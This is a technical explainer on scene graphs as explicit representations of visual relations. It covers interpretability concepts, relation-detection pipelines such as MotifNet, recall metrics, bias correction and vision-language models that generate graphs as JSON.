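# Scene graphs and other explicit representations of visual relations as a way to make vision systems transparent

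## What an explicit relation is, and why it might make a vision system readable

A computer vision system takes an image and produces an output such as a label, a caption or the answer to a question. Most current systems use a neural network, which turns the image into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times and computes the output from the last of them. The intermediate numbers have no labels to show what they represent. In another design, the system first writes a description of which objects are in the image and how they are related, then computes its output from that description. People who build such systems hope that users can read what the output was based on, compare it with the image and correct any errors.

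### One photograph, three descriptions

A digital photograph of a man and a woman on a park bench beside a river is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. Even a small image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Together they encode everything visible in the scene, but no single number represents the bench.

A neural network condenses the grid into a *feature vector*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that later computations use in place of the pixels. Similar photographs tend to get similar vectors, which is useful for search and classification. But no one can identify an entry that records who sits on what, and the vector may barely contain that information. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for this information in CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used network that maps images and captions to feature vectors. Colour became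 decodable in the last two layers, but spatial relations stayed far below the paper's lexical baseline at every layer.

A *scene graph* describes the same photograph as a set of statements:

- man, sits on, bench
- woman, sits on, bench
- man, in front of, river
- woman, next to, man
- bench, in front of, river

Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, recorded the first three lines for a photograph like this one; the other two are similar statements. Each line is a *triplet* of a subject, a *predicate* (the relation word) and an object. In this field, "object" can mean either any thing in the image or the last slot of a triplet. The order of the slots matters, since a dog chasing a man is a different scene from a man chasing a dog.

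*Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) formally defines a scene graph as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of objects, $R$ is the set of available predicates and $E \subseteq V \times R \times V$ is the set of labelled edges. For the bench photograph, $V$ has four members and $E$ has five. Many scene graphs also attach attributes to objects. *Image Retrieval Using Scene Graphs* (Johnson, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) included "boat is white" alongside "man standing on boat", and used whole graphs to search for matching photographs.

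The images Krishna and colleagues collected have an average of 21 objects and 18 relations. Twenty-one objects form 420 ordered pairs, so the annotators left nearly all pairs blank. A missing edge therefore means only that nobody wrote a relation down.

*Scene graph generation* means automatically producing such a graph from an image. The generator that *RelCheck* (2026) uses picks from 50 predicates, including spatial ones ("on", "under"), interactions ("holding", "riding") and possessives ("has", "part of"). A common use of these graphs is *visual question answering* (VQA), which means answering a question in words about an image. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), scene graphs are attractive because the system can answer a question about two objects by looking up an edge instead of finding a pattern in pixels.

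The main alternative is the *end-to-end model*, a network trained as a whole from input to output, whose intermediate results don't have to be readable. Many of today's *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, answer questions this way.

### Transparency and post hoc explanation

"Readable" needs a more precise definition before anyone can test for it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished two ideas it had covered. *Transparency* concerns how a model works. A *post hoc explanation* is computed after the fact and may be informative without showing how the model works.

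Transparency has several senses. A model is *simulatable* if a person can start from the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Lipton adds *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. This sense matters less for scene graphs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three notions, and keeps decision trees simulatable by capping their depth.

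Scene graphs could make a vision system more transparent mainly through decomposability, which Lipton says a model loses when its inputs are anonymous. A feature vector is an anonymous input, whereas "woman, sits on, bench" makes sense on its own. Simulatability depends on size. A person can easily work through five triplets and a two-line rule, but Lipton warns that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

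Any transparency also begins only at the graph. The network that turned pixels into "woman, sits on, bench" is usually as opaque as any other. In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) concede that explanations from systems that reason from detected features cover what follows from the features, but not why the network detected them.

Lipton grants that post hoc explanation has one large advantage: it works on an opaque model without reducing its accuracy. The danger is that the explanation can be plausible but false. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, explains the strategy. The second model's explanation can match what a human player would have said and still misdescribe how the first model chose. Cynthia Rudin's well-known argument for models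 that are interpretable from the outset starts from this danger.

### What a heatmap leaves out

For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a heatmap. As *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes, an attribution method scores each part of the input by its importance to the output and displays the scores as colours over the picture. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and works backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to activation times weight. The pixel scores then add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

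*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoReX, a method for explaining existing networks, with the example of a network that separates teapots from vases. The method is meant to give explanations such as "this is a teapot because the spout is right of the handle." A heatmap can't express that relation, because it gives each place in the image a single score, while "right of" involves two places and an order between them.

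Two imaginary classifiers illustrate the problem. One outputs "teapot" whenever a spout and a handle are both present, and the other does so only when the spout is right of the handle. For a teapot that faces right, both heatmaps can highlight only the spout and the handle. When the pot is turned to face left, the first classifier still outputs "teapot" but the second outputs "vase", a difference that nobody could have predicted from the heatmaps.

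The viewer can see in the photograph that the spout is on the right, but the photograph doesn't show whether the classifier used that relation. This matters here because, as Finzel and colleagues observe, the spout rule fits only teapots that face one way. Anyone who reads the rule will notice that it wrongly excludes teapots facing left, a mistake the heatmap doesn't reveal.

Heatmaps made specifically for relations have the same problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on explaining vision models, examines published heatmaps for "below", "behind" and "above" and concludes that without the captions a reader could hardly tell which relation each one shows. *CREG* (2026) goes further by measuring how a heatmap's scores are distributed around a reference object, so an analyst can check whether they point left, right, up or down. But the analyst has to supply the two objects and the four candidate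 directions, so the relational vocabulary comes from outside the map.

Some decisions depend on this kind of information. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, gives the example of a broken thigh bone. A fracture in the middle of the shaft may mean a cast and some months of rest, while a fracture in the femoral neck can mean a prosthesis. A doctor auditing a classifier would want to know whether it used the crack's position relative to the parts of the bone or only its presence.

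### The argument for explicit relations

Krishna and colleagues ask what vehicle a person in a photograph is riding. Their graph of the photograph contains the triplets "man, riding, carriage" and "horse, pulling, carriage". A short program can find the carriage by looking for an $x$ such that "man, riding, $x$" is in the graph, then find the horse by looking for whatever is pulling the carriage. Anyone who doubts the answer, a horse-drawn carriage, can trace it to these two triplets and compare each with the photograph.

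Suppose instead that the graph had contained "man, riding, horse". The answer would have been wrong, but a person could follow the trace to the one incorrect triplet, change it, and run the program again. This is an *intervention*, and it has no simple counterpart in an end-to-end model, where no single entry records that the man is riding a horse. The usual remedy is to train the model further, with little control over what else changes.

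Rules become open to inspection too, even before any image arrives. Sarkar and colleagues print this one as an example of an interpretable rule:

$$\forall x, y \ (\mathrm{OnTop}(x, y) \land \mathrm{Red}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{AboveRedObject}(y))$$

If $\mathrm{OnTop}(x, y)$ follows the order of "man, sits on, bench", then $x$ is the thing on top, so $y$ lies beneath a red object and the rule is false. The rule is true only if $\mathrm{OnTop}(x, y)$ means that $y$ is on top of $x$. A careful reader can find this ambiguity in a minute, but it would be much harder to find if it were spread over the weights of a network.

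Lipton, writing about European legal proposals that would let people contest automated decisions, concluded that a useful explanation must be based on reasoning from falsifiable propositions and must give people a way to dispute them and change the decision. A triplet fits that requirement well because anyone with the photograph can tell whether the man sits on the bench.

### Four conditions

All of this holds only if the graph is correct, its symbols represent what their names describe, the system's output depends on the graph, and a person can use it. These conditions have to be tested in each system.

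Published figures for the correctness of scene graphs differ widely. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) reports 1,222 errors among the 22,029 nodes of its constructed graphs and 1,874 among 26,283 edges, which makes the edges 92.9% accurate. If errors were independent, an answer that needs three edges would have all three right about 80% of the time. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested graphs that a VLM wrote while moving through simulated houses. Before any repairs, those graphs contained 24.1% of the visible object types and 1.1% of the relations. The two papers used different images and measured different things, since the first paper's node error rate doesn't count objects that were missing from the graphs.

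A symbol's meaning is separate from its accuracy, because a symbol can be consistently wrong. The VLM that Pandey and colleagues tested often labelled a dining table "Table" or "SideTable", and six types of furniture accounted for 61% of its false positives. A person who reads "SideTable" where the graph should say "dining table" will picture the wrong object each time. Predicates can have the same problem. For example, a hypothetical "holding" symbol that switches on whenever a hand is near a cup would look right in most photographs and mislead in the rest.

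A system's answers also may not depend on its graph. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* They had a VLM answer questions about a walk through a house, with a scene graph of the walk as its memory, and then swapped in the graph of a different walk. When the prompt also contained the same facts as text, the swap changed 12 of 800 answers, while simply re-running the evaluation changed 9 to 12. In that setup, a user could have confirmed every triplet in an accurate graph and still learned nothing about where the answers came from.

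Whether people can use a graph has to be tested on people. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which participants predicted what a classifier would do after part of an image was covered. Two kinds of heatmap did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, and average scores were slightly lower with them. A graph raised accuracy from 57% to 86% by showing several sets of image patches that were each sufficient for the classification, and what happened when one or two patches were missing. This result is encouraging for structured explanations in general, but it is only indirect evidence for scene graphs because the nodes were sets of patches and the edges were not named relations between objects.

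### A graph in the path and a graph beside it

Systems that display a scene graph differ in how much they use it to produce their answers, and the display does not show this. Let $x$ be the image and $g(x)$ its graph. Some systems compute the answer from the graph alone, as $f(g(x))$, so anything missing from the graph cannot affect the answer. Others compute the answer directly from the image, as $h(x)$, and only display the graph alongside it. Many compute $f(x, g(x))$, where the answer may depend on the graph, the image or both.

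*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots that write out reasoning steps before they act. It models faithful reasoning as a chain from the observation to the first step, from each step to the next, and from the last step to the action. Each link depends only on the one before it, so the observation affects the action only through the written steps.

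An accompanying graph can still be useful. *RelCheck* uses a generated scene graph as evidence to correct false statements in a VLM's output, which doesn't require knowing how the VLM arrived at them. A problem arises when someone presents such a graph as the reason for the model's output. Bennetot and colleagues discuss a design in which a reasoner justifies a network's output from a separate knowledge base, and object that its explanations describe what the network should have learned rather than what it did learn. Rabold also keeps the original network and fits readable rules to its behaviour afterwards, so he has to measure *fidelity*, or how closely the rules reproduce the network's decisions.

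Making the graph the only path removes that worry but limits what the system can use. Bennetot and colleagues say that a reasoner that works only from detected features truncates the potential of the network, because anything else the network picked up is lost.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on $g(x)$. In VQA, $f$ takes the question $q$ as well, so the formula becomes $f(g(x), q)$, and $f$ can rely on $q$ alone. Garg and colleagues blanked the image at answer time, so that every fact about the walk had to come from the memory. A model they trained with no memory, only the question and the answer options, still got 64.8% right, compared with 33% for guessing. With the scene graph written into the prompt as text, the score was 75.9%.

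## How trained detectors extract objects and relations from an image

Most scene graph generators are neural networks that learn from photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and written down relations. The standard design first draws boxes, then labels the objects, then predicts the predicates, and each step can fail in a different way. The predicate can also often be guessed from the object labels alone, so a triplet can be correct even if the network made little use of the pixels that show the relation.

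### Boxes, labels, pairs and predicates

Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, write the probability of a graph $G$ for an image $I$ as a product with one factor for each step:

$$\Pr(G \mid I) = \underbrace{\Pr(B \mid I)}_{\text{find boxes}}\;\underbrace{\Pr(O \mid B, I)}_{\text{label objects}}\;\underbrace{\Pr(R \mid B, O, I)}_{\text{add relations}}$$

Here $B$ is the set of boxes, $O$ the object labels and $R$ the relations. The formula follows from the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that any of these are independent. It also gives the order of computation in their network, MotifNet.

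MotifNet starts with Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, which proposes boxes that may contain an object and computes a feature vector for each box. A second component then labels each box, for example as "man" or "bench". It processes the boxes from left to right with an LSTM, a network for sequences, so each label can depend on the other boxes and on the labels already chosen.

Next, the system pairs the objects. Since the order of subject and object matters, $n$ objects form $n(n-1)$ pairs, so 20 objects form $20 \times 19 = 380$ pairs. The last component assigns each pair either a predicate or a "background" label, which means no relation. With 50 predicates, those 380 pairs allow 19,000 possible triplets.

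To choose a predicate, the classifier typically combines the features of the two objects, their labels and the features of the *union box*, the smallest rectangle that contains both. Some systems add explicit geometry. *VLPrompt-PSG* (Zhou, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) computes the horizontal and vertical offset between the centres of the two boxes, their relative size, their overlap and the proportions of each.

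When the detector misses an object, which is an error in the first factor, $\Pr(B \mid I)$, all of that object's relations are lost. In one photograph from Zellers and colleagues, MotifNet failed to detect a house and lost five relations. Because a relation needs both of its objects, a detector that finds 80% of objects will find both ends of only about 64% of relations if its misses are independent. In *RelateAnything*, Neau (2026) kept a detector's weights fixed and varied only its confidence threshold and the maximum number of boxes. On the most common benchmark, this changed the share of relations with both ends detected by 19 points, whereas all the published methods on the leaderboard that Neau examined were within 4.3 points of each other.

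The second factor, $\Pr(O \mid B, I)$, is the probability of the object labels given the boxes and the image. A wrong label makes every triplet about that object wrong, and it can also lead to a wrong predicate because the predicate classifier uses the labels.

The third factor, $\Pr(R \mid B, O, I)$, can produce the wrong predicate, the wrong direction or a relation between unrelated objects. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scene Graphs* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dog sitting inside a car, which a model may turn into "dog, driving, car" or even "car, sitting inside, dog". A model can also lose credit over wording alone, because the benchmark that Zellers and colleagues used treats "wears" and "wearing" as separate predicates.

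Engineering choices can also remove edges. MotifNet labels every pair as unrelated if the boxes don't overlap, because nearly all annotated relations are between overlapping boxes. Even with a perfect predicate classifier, this rule would limit the system to finding 91% of the annotated relations. A reader of the graph can't tell whether an edge between two distant objects is missing because of this rule or because the network found no relation.

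### How the task developed

An early system called Visual Phrases covered 13 common relations and needed a separate detector for each complete combination, such as "person riding horse". This doesn't scale, because $N$ object categories and $K$ predicates form $N^2K$ combinations. Lu, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Relationship Detection with Language Priors*, worked with 100 categories and 70 predicates, which makes 700,000 combinations, most of them too rare to learn one by one. Objects and predicates are much more common on their own, so Lu and colleagues learned them separately and multiplied two scores for each candidate triplet. The first score is visual:

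$$V = P_i(O_1)\,\big(z_k^{\top}\,\mathrm{CNN}(O_1, O_2) + s_k\big)\,P_j(O_2)$$

$P_i(O_1)$ and $P_j(O_2)$ are the probabilities that the two boxes contain objects of categories $i$ and $j$. The middle part scores predicate $k$ from the image features of the union box, with learned parameters $z_k$ and $s_k$. The second score uses only words:

$$f = w_k^{\top}\,[\mathrm{word2vec}(t_i),\, \mathrm{word2vec}(t_j)] + b_k$$

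Word2vec turns each object's name, $t_i$ or $t_j$, into a list of 300 numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. "Horse" and "elephant" have similar lists, so the model can give "person, riding, elephant" a reasonable score even if its training images only show people riding horses. Training also raises $f$ for relations that are frequent in the data, which keeps the score for "dog, driving, car" low. Since $f$ doesn't depend on the image, from the start these detectors relied partly on which relations are common.

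Lu and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 images with 37,993 relations. Visual Genome, built by Krishna and colleagues, is far larger. Stanford University's page for it lists 108,077 images, 3.8 million object instances and 2.3 million relationships. The dataset card on Hugging Face gives averages of 35 objects and 21 relations per image, which are higher than those in the first version of the paper. Crowd workers described an average of 42 regions of each image in short phrases. Krishna and colleagues turned each phrase into a small graph and merged the graphs for each image into one.

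Because workers could write whatever they liked, the data contain about 37,000 different predicates. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 92% of these have no more than 10 instances. Most researchers therefore use a reduced version, often called VG150, with the 150 most frequent object categories and the 50 most frequent predicates. It dates from 2017, and *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) still uses it.

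*Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (2017), which introduced this reduced version, also changed how the predictions influence each other. Its network has a small recurrent unit for every object and another for every edge. In each round, each object unit receives a summary of the states of its edges, and each edge unit receives a summary of the states of its objects. Messages never pass directly between two objects or between two edges. After a few rounds, evidence for "riding" on an edge can raise the score for "horse" at one end of that edge, and vice versa.

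Other systems predict objects and relations jointly, which replaces the last two factors with $\Pr(O, R \mid B, I)$. Many recent ones build on DETR, an object detector that uses a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. DETR has a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, and each query gathers information from the whole image and outputs one object or nothing. According to Neau, the one-stage generators SGTR, RelTR and EGTR predict subject, object and predicate from a single set of queries. They no longer label the objects in one stage and classify the pairs in another, but Neau notes that they still use the predicted object classes to predict relations.

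A box around a man on a bench also contains much of the bench and some of the river behind him. *Panoptic Scene Graph Generation* (2022) replaced boxes with segments, giving each object a mask $m_i \in \{0,1\}^{H \times W}$ that marks its pixels. Segments also suit regions without a clear shape, such as sky or grass. The paper's dataset, PSG, matches the segments of COCO, another image collection, to the boxes of Visual Genome and carries over some of the predicates. PSG has 49,000 images and 56 predicates, according to *DSFlash* (2026), which describes a real-time generator.

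*A Review and Efficient Implementation of Scene Graph Generation Metrics* (2024) lists both one-stage models for this task and older designs that researchers adapted to it, including MotifNet. Exact outlines help locate objects but don't determine which predicate applies. Zhou and colleagues show a person cleaning an elephant while on its back, and warn that a vision-only model can easily misclassify the relation as "riding". They attribute such errors to unbalanced data. The three most frequent predicates make up more than half of the PSG dataset. Vision-language models can now write scene graphs as text, but they, like the models above, are often trained or tested on human annotations with the same imbalance.

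### Recall@K and mean recall

A generator outputs a list of triplets ranked by score. An annotated triplet counts as found if a triplet in the list has the same two labels, the same predicate, and boxes that each sufficiently overlap the corresponding annotated box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is usually 0.5. *Recall@K* is the share of annotated triplets found among the generator's $K$ highest-ranked predictions, where $K$ is usually 20, 50 or 100.

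Lu and colleagues chose recall over average precision, a common score for object detectors, because annotators can't write down every relation. If a model outputs a correct "person, taller than, person" that nobody annotated, it counts as an error under average precision. Recall avoids that penalty, but false triplets lower it only by taking up places among the first $K$.

Recall also gives every triplet equal weight, so frequent predicates dominate it. *Mean recall* (mR@K) corrects for this by computing recall separately for each predicate and averaging the results:

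$$\mathrm{mR@}K = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathrm{R}_p\mathrm{@}K$$

Suppose the annotations contain seven "on" triplets and three "riding" triplets, and a generator finds every "on" but no "riding". Its recall is 70%, because it found seven of the ten triplets. Its mean recall is 50%, the average of 100% for "on" and 0% for "riding". A generator that finds four of the "on" triplets and all three "riding" triplets also has a recall of 70%, but its mean recall is about 79%.

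Zellers and colleagues sorted the relations in VG150 by type and found that 90.9% are geometric ("above", "behind") or possessive ("has", "wearing"). Only 8.7% describe activities such as "carrying" or "eating". A generator could therefore omit every activity and still score well on plain recall, even though a reader needs those triplets to learn what is happening in the photograph.

Researchers also report recall in three settings, which show roughly how much errors in each factor of the formula lower recall. MotifNet's Recall@50 was 65.2% when it received the true boxes and labels, 35.8% when it received only the true boxes and 27.2% when it received only the image. Most of the drop therefore came from labelling the objects. Tang and colleagues later rebuilt the model with a stronger detector and reached 66.0%, 39.1% and 32.1% in the same settings. Recall with true boxes and labels hardly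 changed, so the better detector did little to improve the choice of predicate.

### Predicting the predicate without looking

Zellers and colleagues also measured how well one part of a triplet can be guessed from the others without the image. Given the two object labels, the most frequent predicate for that pair is correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent include the correct one 97% of the time. The predicate, however, gives little information about the objects.

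Zellers and colleagues turned this into a baseline that looks up the two object labels in a table of training statistics and outputs the most frequent predicates for that pair. A stricter version also requires the boxes to overlap. When the true labels and boxes are supplied, neither version uses the image's pixels. The table below compares the stricter version with MotifNet and with the message-passing model, which they rebuilt on their own detector.

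| Recall@50 | True boxes and labels supplied | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing, rebuilt | 59.3% | 20.7% |
| Frequency table with overlap | 60.6% | 26.2% |
| MotifNet | 65.2% | 27.2% |

The frequency table beat the message-passing model in both settings. MotifNet did better, but only by one point when all three systems started from the image. MotifNet also contains its own version of the table. Its predicate probabilities for objects $i$ and $j$ are

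$$\Pr(x_{i \to j} \mid B, O) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_r\, g_{i,j} + w_{o_i, o_j}\big)$$

where $g_{i,j}$ combines the context and image features of the pair. The vector $w_{o_i,o_j}$ depends only on the two labels and gives each predicate a head start according to what is usual for them. The rest of the network then mainly has to learn when a scene departs from the usual.

The table is still hard to beat on frequent predicates. Neau compared it with a new model on PSG, and the table chose the annotated predicate for 50.9% of relations, while the model did so for 43.3%. When Neau averaged over predicates instead, the model scored 31.6% and the table 20.7%. The comparison favours the table in one respect, since it received the true object categories and Neau's model received none. The image clearly contributed something, because the model was right and the table wrong for 12.8% of all relations.

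A triplet such as "man, riding, bicycle" may reflect the training data rather than what the system detected in the image, which limits its value for transparency. If most training pairs of a man and a bicycle had the predicate "riding", the system might output the same triplet for a man who is pushing his bicycle. Someone who checks a random sample of triplets against photographs will find most of them correct, because most scenes are usual. The errors are concentrated in unusual scenes, where a person would have the most reason to consult the graph. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a trained model output "holding" for a girl and a kite that she wasn't touching.

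Statistics like these can also help a model. Tang and colleagues point out that they favor "person, reading, book" over "person, eating, book", and people use context in the same way when part of a scene is unclear. But the graph shows "holding" in the same form whether the model based it on the girl's hand or on the words "girl" and "kite", so a reader can't tell which it used.

### Subtracting the usual answer

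Tang and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no retraining of an existing model. They call it *total direct effect* (TDE), a term from causal inference. For each pair of objects, the model computes its predicate scores twice. The first pass is normal. In the second, the visual features $x$ of the two objects are blanked out by replacing them with the average features $\bar{x}$ of the training set, while the object labels $z$ and the rest of the image stay the same. The second set of scores represents what the model would have predicted without seeing these particular objects, and the method subtracts it from the first:

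$$y^{\dagger} = y(x, z) - y(\bar{x}, z)$$

Take a dog standing on a surfboard, with invented scores:

| Predicate | Normal pass | Features blanked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| standing on | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| sitting on | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The ordinary model outputs "on", and would have done so even with the dog and surfboard blanked out. After the subtraction, it outputs "standing on", because that relation's score depended more than any other on how the dog looked.

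The subtraction can also discard visual evidence. In the simplest version that Tang and colleagues tested, the score is the sum of three terms: one for the features of the two objects, one for the union box and one for the labels. The last two are identical in both passes, so they cancel. This removes the bias towards answering from the labels, but also whatever the union box contributed, including any view of the space between the girl's hand and the kite.

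Tang and colleagues compared the correction with *reweighting*, a standard remedy that makes errors on rare predicates count more during training. The table shows results for their rebuilt MotifNet, given the true boxes and labels. The last column counts only triplets that never occurred in the training data.

| Method | Recall@50 | Mean recall@50 | Recall@50, unseen triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 66.0% | 14.6% | 10.9% |
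| Reweighting | 57.0% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| TDE | 46.2% | 25.5% | 14.4% |

Mean recall rose by almost 11 points, and plain recall fell by almost 20. When the model started from the image alone, mean recall rose from 5.5% to 8.2% and plain recall fell from 32.1% to 16.9%. The last column matters because a model can't have memorized the frequency of a triplet absent from its training data. Reweighting improved mean recall but almost eliminated correct predictions for these unseen triplets, while the subtraction improved both mean recall and predictions for unseen triplets.

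The loss in plain recall may partly reflect how the benchmark scores more specific predicates. Tang and colleagues found that the corrected model often replaced a frequent predicate with a more specific one, such as "standing on" or "parked on" where the annotator had written "on". The benchmark marks this as an error even if the new predicate describes the photograph better. In a separate test that supports their reading, they searched for images using captions, with the generated graphs as the only information about each image. The correct image was among the first 20 of 1,000 for 17.0% of captions with the corrected graphs, up from 11.6%.

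But some of the new predicates are worse. In their supplementary material, Tang and colleagues admit that the correction overemphasizes actions, and give the example of "holding" between a pole and a sign, where "on" would be more natural. The recall figures don't separate such errors from the improvements, so the real decline is smaller than the 20-point drop.

In later work, developers can adjust the balance between recall and mean recall. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* gives each predicate $c$ a weight $w_c = \max\{(\eta/f_c)^{\delta}, 1\}$, where $f_c$ is its frequency in the training set and the developer chooses $\eta$ and $\delta$. Stronger weighting raises mean recall but lowers plain recall. Two graphs of the same photograph may therefore differ because of these settings rather than because of what the networks detected.

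Unlike weighting, the subtraction tests each triplet separately. A large difference for "man, riding, bicycle" means that the features of this man and this bicycle raised the score, and a difference near zero means that the model would have scored the triplet about the same without them. Tang and colleagues use the difference only to choose the predicate, but a system could also display it beside each triplet as a warning. The warning would be imperfect, since average features don't correspond to any real object and the network's response to them may be unreliable.

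Neau's RelateAnything instead receives only the pixels and box coordinates, without object labels. It therefore can't infer a relation from the objects' names, although it may still recognize the objects from their appearance. With true boxes on VG150, which it hadn't trained on, it reached 53.3% Recall@50 and 28.2% mean recall. OvSGTR, an earlier model that also received the true labels, reached 39.9% and 10.4%. Neau also tested RelateAnything on SpatialSense, a set of true and false spatial statements that people wrote to be difficult for models, balanced so that guessing scores 50. RelateAnything scored 69.0, but a baseline that received only the box coordinates scored 68.8.

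## How vision-language models write scene graphs

Most of the detectors described so far choose each predicate from a fixed list, usually of about 50. If "leaning against" isn't on the list, a detector can only label a ladder against a wall as "on" or "near", or leave the relation out. Vision-language models can handle any phrase, so they don't have this limit. Many of them also write the whole graph as text instead of classifying pairs of objects.

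### From a fixed list to open vocabulary

*Open-vocabulary scene graph generation* means predicting relations that had no labelled examples in training. To test it, researchers divide a dataset's predicates into seen ones, which the model may learn from, and unseen ones, which appear only in the test.

*Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. Matching systems convert the appearance of an object pair and each candidate phrase into vectors, then pick the phrase whose vector is most similar to the pair's. Adding a predicate then only requires typing it in. OvSGTR, a 2024 model built on the DETR detector, aligns image features with words this way. Generating systems use a VLM to write the relations as language. PGSG, also from 2024, was an early example, and LLaVA-SpaceSGG is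 a later one, a VLM with 13 billion parameters fine-tuned with an emphasis on spatial relations.

Both kinds can output new predicates, but they are much less accurate on them. In *CAGE-SGG*, Guang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained matching systems on 35 frequent predicates from Visual Genome and held out 15 rarer ones. The best earlier system they tested had a mean recall@50 of 26.4% on the seen predicates and 12.8% on the unseen ones. Their own system reached 28.9% and 17.6%. Some of the gap between seen and unseen predicates may exist because the unseen ones were also rarer.

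### The graph as text

A generating system needs a text format for the graph. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, use JSON, a common format for structured data. Part of the graph for the bench photograph would look like this, with invented coordinates:

```json
{
  "objects": [
    {"id": "man.1",   "bbox": [120, 200, 350, 700]},
    {"id": "bench.2", "bbox": [80, 420, 640, 760]}
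  ],
  "relationships": [
    {"subject": "man.1", "predicate": "sits on", "object": "bench.2"}
  ]
}
```

The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, and the number in "man.1" distinguishes this man from any others. The VLM writes the text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If $I$ is the image, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ everything written before token $t$, the probability of the whole text is

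$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

When the model writes "sits on", the words "man" and "bench" are already in $y_{<t}$. It can therefore predict the predicate from the object names as well as from the image, as MotifNet could.

When a VLM omits a relation, its text doesn't show how close that relation came to being included. MotifNet scored every pair of overlapping boxes, so a developer could look this up.

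A model can also write text that isn't a valid graph. Chen and colleagues describe a model that listed "desk.9", "desk.10", "desk.11" and so on, all with identical coordinates. Before any special training, Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, produced invalid output for 54% of the images in their Visual Genome test.

### Rewarding a graph instead of its tokens

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL in two stages and called the result R1-SGG. The first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model to give each token of the annotated graph a higher probability, given an image and a prompt. All tokens count equally in the training loss, so writing a coordinate as 121 instead of 120 is penalized as a wrong token even though it barely moves the box. The loss does not measure how well the boxes overlap.

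The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight graphs for the same image, and a program gives each graph $i$ a reward $r_i$ by comparing it with the annotated graph. Each graph's *advantage* is its reward relative to the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training then makes graphs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The format part of the reward is 1 if the answer is inside the required tags and contains the words "object" and "relationships", and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues compared three rewards for the content.

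*Hard Recall* is the share of annotated triplets that the graph reproduces, with the same strict matching of labels and boxes as in Recall@K. A second version accepts similar words in place of exact labels. *Soft Recall* gives partial credit throughout. It first pairs the predicted objects $v_i$ with the annotated objects $\tilde{v}_j$, one to one, so that the total cost is as low as possible:

$$\mathrm{cost}(v_i, \tilde{v}_j) = \lambda_1\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(c_i, \tilde{c}_j)\big) + \lambda_2\big(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, \tilde{b}_j)\big) + \lambda_3 \lVert b_i - \tilde{b}_j \rVert_1$$

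Here $c$ is an object's name, $b$ is its box, IoU is the overlap between two boxes, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The reward for each paired object is higher when its name and box are closer to the annotation. The reward for each relation between paired objects is the product of the word similarities for subject, predicate and object. Suppose the annotation is "man, riding, horse" and the model writes "person, on, horse". With invented similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 1, the reward for the relation is 0.48, whereas Hard Recall would give 0.

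Hard Recall still worked best for rare predicates, with a mean recall of 11.4%, against 9.6% for the version with similar words and 5.6% for Soft Recall. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward should match the final metric even if the model seldom earns it. Partial credit may also have encouraged the model to use common words, since it gets some reward for "on" wherever the annotator wrote "standing on".

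The table shows what each stage added to the seven-billion-parameter model, measured by Hard Recall. "Invalid" is the share of outputs that a program couldn't read as a graph.

| | Invalid, VG150 | Recall | Mean recall | Invalid, PSG | Recall | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 38.0% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 39.5% | 9.6% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
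| Fine-tuning and rewards | 0.1% | 23.8% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% |

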